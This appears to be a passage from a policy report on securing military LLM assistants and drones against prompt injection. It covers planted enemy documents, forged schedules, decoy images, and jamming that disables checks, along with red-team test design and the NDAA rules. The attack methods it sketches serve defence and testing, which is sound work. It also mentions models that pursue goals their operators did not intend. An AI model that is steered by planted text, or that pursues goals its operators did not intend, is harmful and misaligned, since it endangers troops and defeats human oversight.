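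### When the enemy is the source

Civilian guidance often begins with choosing good data. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* summarises advice from the British, American, Australian and New Zealand governments to use only authoritative sources where possible. An intelligence section cannot follow this advice because its job is to read enemy papers and radio traffic.

A command-and-control system's sources are hard to sort into trusted and untrusted. A patrol may be trustworthy, but its report may repeat what a villager heard from an enemy soldier. A deserter may describe his own unit honestly but be wrong about the next one. NATO armies have long handled this by grading the source from A to F for reliability and the information separately from 1 to 6 for credibility. A tag on each report that kept both grades and recorded who had told whom would suit the system better than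 one that marked the report only as trusted or untrusted.

Inherited tags create a further difficulty. Suppose one passage in twenty comes from the enemy, and each answer draws on ten passages selected independently. The share of answers with at least some enemy material is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the policy blocked action on all of them, the assistant would be useless for two questions in five, and officers would soon look for a way around the policy. If it only displayed a warning, officers would see it so often that they might stop reading it. Tagging each statement separately would reduce the problem, because an officer could act on the radar count even if another sentence in the answer came from the folder.

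Someone also has to assign the original tags correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that most designs treat the user's own words as trusted. If an officer pastes an intercepted message into a question, these designs will trust the enemy's text as if the officer had written it. They also point out that one system treats a value with no tag as trusted. For a headquarters, it would be safer to treat such values as untrusted.

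*AI Data Security*, a joint government guide, recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. If each camera signs its images, an enemy cannot insert a fake one without stealing a key. But the signature shows only which camera took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, so a camera pointed at an inflatable tank will produce a correctly signed picture of it. Ma and colleagues point out that a signed advertisement is authentic even though the user never asked the agent to act on it. Checking for the user's request as well would not exclude the decoy picture, because the officer did ask for pictures from that camera.

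### Isolated networks, small models and jamming

A closed network makes it harder to steal data, but also harder to keep defences up to date. A supplier can update an online filter as soon as the new version is trained. On an isolated network, staff have to bring the update in, test it and approve it, while the enemy practises against the old version. The US Army's quicker approval of software for its new command network would help if it also covered models and filters. Source tags and fixed rules need fewer such updates because they do not have to recognise the latest wording of an attack.

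The choice of model affects how much an enemy gains from practising attacks beforehand. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a contest in which attacks did not transfer easily between open models and leading commercial ones. A brigade that ran an open model would lose that protection, because the enemy could practise on the same model.

A drone that loses its link may have to rely on a model small enough to run on board. Small models are often easier to fool, but training matters too. Chen and colleagues report that a 27-billion-parameter model they trained matched the security of GPT-5.5, which they estimate to be at least a hundred times larger. But at two bytes each, its parameters take up 54 gigabytes, too much for many small drones. Compressing them to four bits each would reduce this to 13.5 gigabytes but might weaken the model's resistance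 to hostile content, so an army would have to test the compressed version. CaMeL's extra tokens would also use more of the drone's time and battery power. A small drone may do better with no language model, only a detector that outputs labels.

Jamming can remove the checks that the other defences depend on. A drone that has lost its link can still verify a signature with a stored key, but it cannot receive a warning that the enemy captured the matching signing key an hour ago. It also cannot request the officer's approval or compare a report with the ground radar. An enemy who has planted a false report therefore has a reason to jam the link, since these checks could expose it.

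Designers have to decide in advance what the software does when a check is unavailable. If it refuses every task, the enemy can ground the drones by jamming alone, but if it goes ahead without the check, jamming helps the forgery succeed. The brigade could set a different rule for each kind of task. A drone already watching the bridge could stay until its time ran out and then fly home, but it could not accept a new destination or attack anything until the link returned.

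## Testing, procurement rules and the pressure to field quickly

An army that buys an assistant with these defences still has to find out whether they work together, because the brigade depends on the whole system, from the scanner to the drone. Published tests mostly cover one part at a time, such as a model, a filter or a sign in front of a camera.

### Testing the whole system

A red team that attacks only the model pastes hostile text into its context and records what the model does. To test a brigade's whole system, the team would put that text in a folder, leave the folder in a truck on a training area, and wait for a patrol to find it.

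An attack that works on the model alone in the laboratory may fail against the full system, because the scanner may garble the planted sentence or the software may cut it in half before indexing it. But testing the model alone can also miss failures, because the test ends when the model answers. It would not show a false note being saved to memory, or the command checker accepting a flight to the wrong ford.

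The chance that one planted document causes harm is a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(model misled) × P(software allows it) × P(officer approves)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. As an invented example, suppose the search retrieves a planted order 30 per cent of the time, the model follows it 2 per cent of the time, the software allows half of the resulting actions and the officer approves 80 per cent of those. The attack then succeeds 0.24 per cent of the time. A forged schedule with no order in it might mislead the model 90 per cent of the time and always pass the software. With the same retrieval and approval rates, that attack succeeds 21.6 per cent of the time. Most published scores measure only the second factor, and only for planted orders, so a buyer who relied on them could miss the larger risk.

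The test data should resemble what the brigade reads, so testers need old captured documents and radio transcripts with hostile items mixed in. They should also count how many genuine orders the assistant translates correctly. The attacking team could first try with only what an outsider would know, then try again knowing which model and filters the brigade uses.

No realistic number of attacks can show that a model is safe enough. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

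1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

An attack success rate of 1 in 50,000 would keep the total risk from 500 planted items below 1 per cent. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need to try about 150,000 different attacks without any succeeding. Automated tools that keep rewording the same few tricks are unlikely to supply that many different attacks.

Testers can avoid this problem by assuming that the attack on the model has already worked. They replace the model with a program that sends the most harmful tool calls they can think of, and record which ones the permissions and the checker stop. They do not have to write prompts that fool the model. The result stays valid when the supplier updates the model, provided that the surrounding software and its permissions stay the same. The test cannot measure how often a false summary deceives an officer, so that still requires an exercise with people.

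The other tests need repeating after every change of model and every new data source, tool or system prompt. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 2 to 4 per cent, testers would need to run about 1,100 attacks on each version, which software can do automatically. Like Gray Swan, the testers should keep some of the attacks secret from the supplier.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends comparing test results with acceptable failure rates written into the test plan beforehand. Apollo, which tests AI models, is mainly concerned with models that pursue goals their operators did not intend, but the advice applies equally to injection. Programme managers who set the limit after seeing the results, with a delivery date approaching, will be tempted to choose one the system already meets.

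### What the Pentagon has tested

The Pentagon programme closest to this kind of test is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which the research agency DARPA announced in 2025. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled military systems under operational conditions, combining physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. Testing these together is useful because an enemy could jam a drone's link and show it a false sign at the same time. DARPA's public description covers aims and methods but gives no success rates. SABER focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles, so its red team would not necessarily test an assistant that reads captured papers.

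In a pilot that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three LLMs on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. This suggests that people who know the work can find many faults, but the total doesn't show how often the models fail, and tests by medical staff don't show how the models would handle documents planted by an enemy.

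In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. He called the old office redundant and expected to save over $300 million a year. Congress has since barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first sending it a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The rule does not require those teams to test LLM assistants.

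### The defence law for fiscal 2026

That rule is part of the annual defence law (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The law also sets the main requirements for AI security.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Put a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy in place | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security | 31 August 2026 |
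| 1513 | Update Congress on the security framework for suppliers | 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up an assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Complete the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy that sets standards for testing and monitoring and addresses a list of threats, including "adversarial prompt injection", data leakage and model tampering. The list does not mention false information, so the Pentagon could cover every item and still have no rule about forged movement schedules.

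*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, and to put that framework into contracts. The framework must cover risks such as insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. The section sets no date for finishing the framework. Even a strict framework would not solve the brigade's main problem, because the brigade's own patrol can bring in hostile text even if the supplier protects its model perfectly against theft and tampering.

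Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year and a compromise would do serious harm. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. Maven as a whole easily passes the threshold, but an agent that one targeting cell builds on Maven might not if the Pentagon counts it as a separate system.

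Neither the section 1512 policy nor the report to Congress appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either is late. Basumallik and colleagues report that by 30 June no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up a committee on advanced AI, which the law also requires. The Pentagon can meet the law's requirements for reports and briefings to Congress without telling anyone else.

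Since 8 September, a public rule has required Pentagon software teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to have a person approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The teams must also record the models and versions they used. The rule covers only software development, but keeping the same record for each answer from a command assistant would help investigators.

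The supplier framework may be delayed further. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon is to build it into an existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, planned for November, to look for ways to reduce paperwork.

### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

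The House of Representatives passed its version of the next defence bill on 22 July. It includes a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In early December negotiators had not yet released the final text but expected to do so within days (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

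Under a subcommittee draft from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an incident would include any event in which an AI system operates outside its approved limits, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A planted order that the command checker stopped would probably qualify as a near miss. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fix was in place before continuing to use the system.

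*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the proposal does not make clear who must report incidents. The proposal also protects people only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone", which may not reassure a contractor whose contract is up for renewal. The firm, which advises contractors, adds that companies might become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models.

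The draft would also fill a gap in Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons but probably not assistants. It would require the Pentagon to write rules within a year for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including software for developing targets. The rules would have to cover testing, audit records and what happens after a material change to a model or its data. They would apply to an assistant that drafts target summaries.

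### The dispute over speed

Hegseth's January strategy says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Lawfare, it also created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with anything that slows AI adoption, and called for weighing risks "as if we were at war". Lawfare doubts that the assessment framework will be as safety-oriented as the law's wording suggests. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney writes that the new legal duties coincide with the strategy's demand for "30-day AI Model Parity", which means that staff should have the newest models within 30 days of release.

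Old models are often easier to attack, which is the best security argument for fielding quickly. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's injection test, so a headquarters that waited a year for approval would have spent that year with the weaker model. Early use also exposes faults. It did so with the first version of the Army's new command network, and the developers reported fixing many of them within weeks. In Ukraine, a new paint scheme can make a detector out of date, so a slow update would be a weakness.

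These examples support fast updates more than skipping tests. The brigade would know a new model was safer only because somebody had tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol, also a recent model, did much worse than Opus 5 on the same test. The Army's repairs likewise followed a critical security review.

Critics argue that the Pentagon is fielding these systems before it can assess them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said it was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) notes that GenAI.mil has had more than 1.7 million users. He argues that each new account, stored file and software connection gives an enemy another way in. He also expects convenience to make people less careful, as when players of the video game War Thunder posted restricted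 documents to win arguments about weapons. Those leaks happened without AI, and Cody gives no test results, so his argument is plausible but does not show that chat assistants have made people more careless.

The timetable is stronger evidence for the critics. The assessment framework is due more than 17 months after the law was enacted, while the January strategy allows 30 days to field a new model. Gray Swan published results for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 and 5 within about eight months. At that pace, a headquarters could change its model several times before the Pentagon has a standard way to assess any of them.

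The House draft is an attempt to satisfy both sides. Its objective is to put new models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of release, after security reviews that include adversarial testing. That is possible if testers have prepared their attacks in advance and can run them automatically. A full exercise with staff and planted documents would probably take longer. If testing is incomplete on the thirtieth day, an official could lawfully wait, because the draft calls 30 days an objective. But officials may still feel pressure to field the model, because they tend to work towards the numbers they have to report, and the draft would require annual reports to Congress on progress towards the target but not on how many attacks succeeded.

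Fielding new models at the same speed for every use makes little sense. A new model could start drafting leave rosters the week it comes out, because a failure there would have few serious consequences. Staff in a targeting cell could keep using the version they had tested until the new model had been tried in an exercise.

### Who is responsible for which part

On 4 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI companies have a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing". Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that he was talking about "cyber weapons", meaning models such as Anthropic's Mythos that could help people break into computers. His remark concerned the damage a model might do in the wrong hands and left open who should protect a military assistant from hostile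 documents. The model's developer could not provide that protection alone.

If an order planted in a folder diverts a brigade's drone, everyone involved has a defence. The model supplier can point to a low attack success rate, the contractor can say the Army asked for the permissions the system had, and the officer can say they approved what the screen showed. It is easier to assign responsibility before an accident, based on what each party can change.

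| Party | What it controls | What a buyer could require |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training and new versions | Injection results for each version, and notice before any change |
| Contractor | Retrieval, tools, permissions and logs | A test in which a hijacked model attacks the rest of the system |
| Military user | Data sources, limits and approvals | Exercises with planted documents, and records of what staff rejected |

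Someone must also be responsible for the combined system. The best candidate is the official who authorises its use, because that official can ask all three parties for evidence and refuse permission if one does not provide it. The Pentagon's doctrine already holds commanders responsible for strikes, but a commander in the field cannot inspect a model's training or a contractor's code.

Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The disclosure condition rewards companies for reporting weaknesses, but the specification condition is harder to apply to a language model than to an aircraft part, because nobody can specify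 precisely how a model will respond to every document.

New rules could also miss some of the companies involved. Section 1513 applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. A developer that only publishes an open-weight model has no such agreement, so the contractor that runs the model would have to do the developer's share of the testing. Vincent describes a Senate bill by Jim Banks and Gillibrand that would make companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The nine companies building applications for the Army's command network share $93.6 million, so that work alone would not bring any of them under the bill, even though a flaw in one application could expose the others' data.

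Buyers may also have trouble getting the information they need. In October the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce the administration's rules against ideological bias in AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The templates state that what a contractor can disclose depends on its relationship with the model's developer. The White House policy behind them says vendors may have to reveal system prompts, filters and fine-tuning, which a security tester would also want to see. But the policy does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

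Suppliers also have reason to be cautious about imposing their own safeguards. The president's June memorandum on AI directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Mondaq. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might worry about how the Pentagon would interpret a decision to suspend a feature until a vulnerability was fixed. A contract could prevent that worry by stating when a supplier may restrict a feature for security reasons and how much warning it must give.

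### Guidance from allies

Britain's guidance is the clearest on who does what. The government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, sets separate duties for developers, system operators and those who control a system's data. In the brigade's case, the Army would have duties both as operator and as controller of the data. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, issued in November 2024, requires its main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. In its advice on prompt injection, the NCSC goes further than the American law by accepting that some jobs may be unsuitable for an LLM.

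Australia is one of the countries that issued the May 2026 joint guidance on AI agents. Freestone's personal proposal to keep agents out of command systems is the strictest from Australia.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including clear human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves unexpectedly. The principles apply to all military AI, so they offer little specific help with an agent that reads enemy documents. NATO's revised 2024 strategy called for a shared network of AI testing facilities, which would be useful now that the alliance's headquarters runs Maven.

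The joint guidance on agents, which ranks containing risk above efficiency, conflicts most directly with the Pentagon's January strategy. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, is one of the agencies behind the guidance. An American programme manager therefore has official support for following either document, but only the strategy includes a 30-day target.
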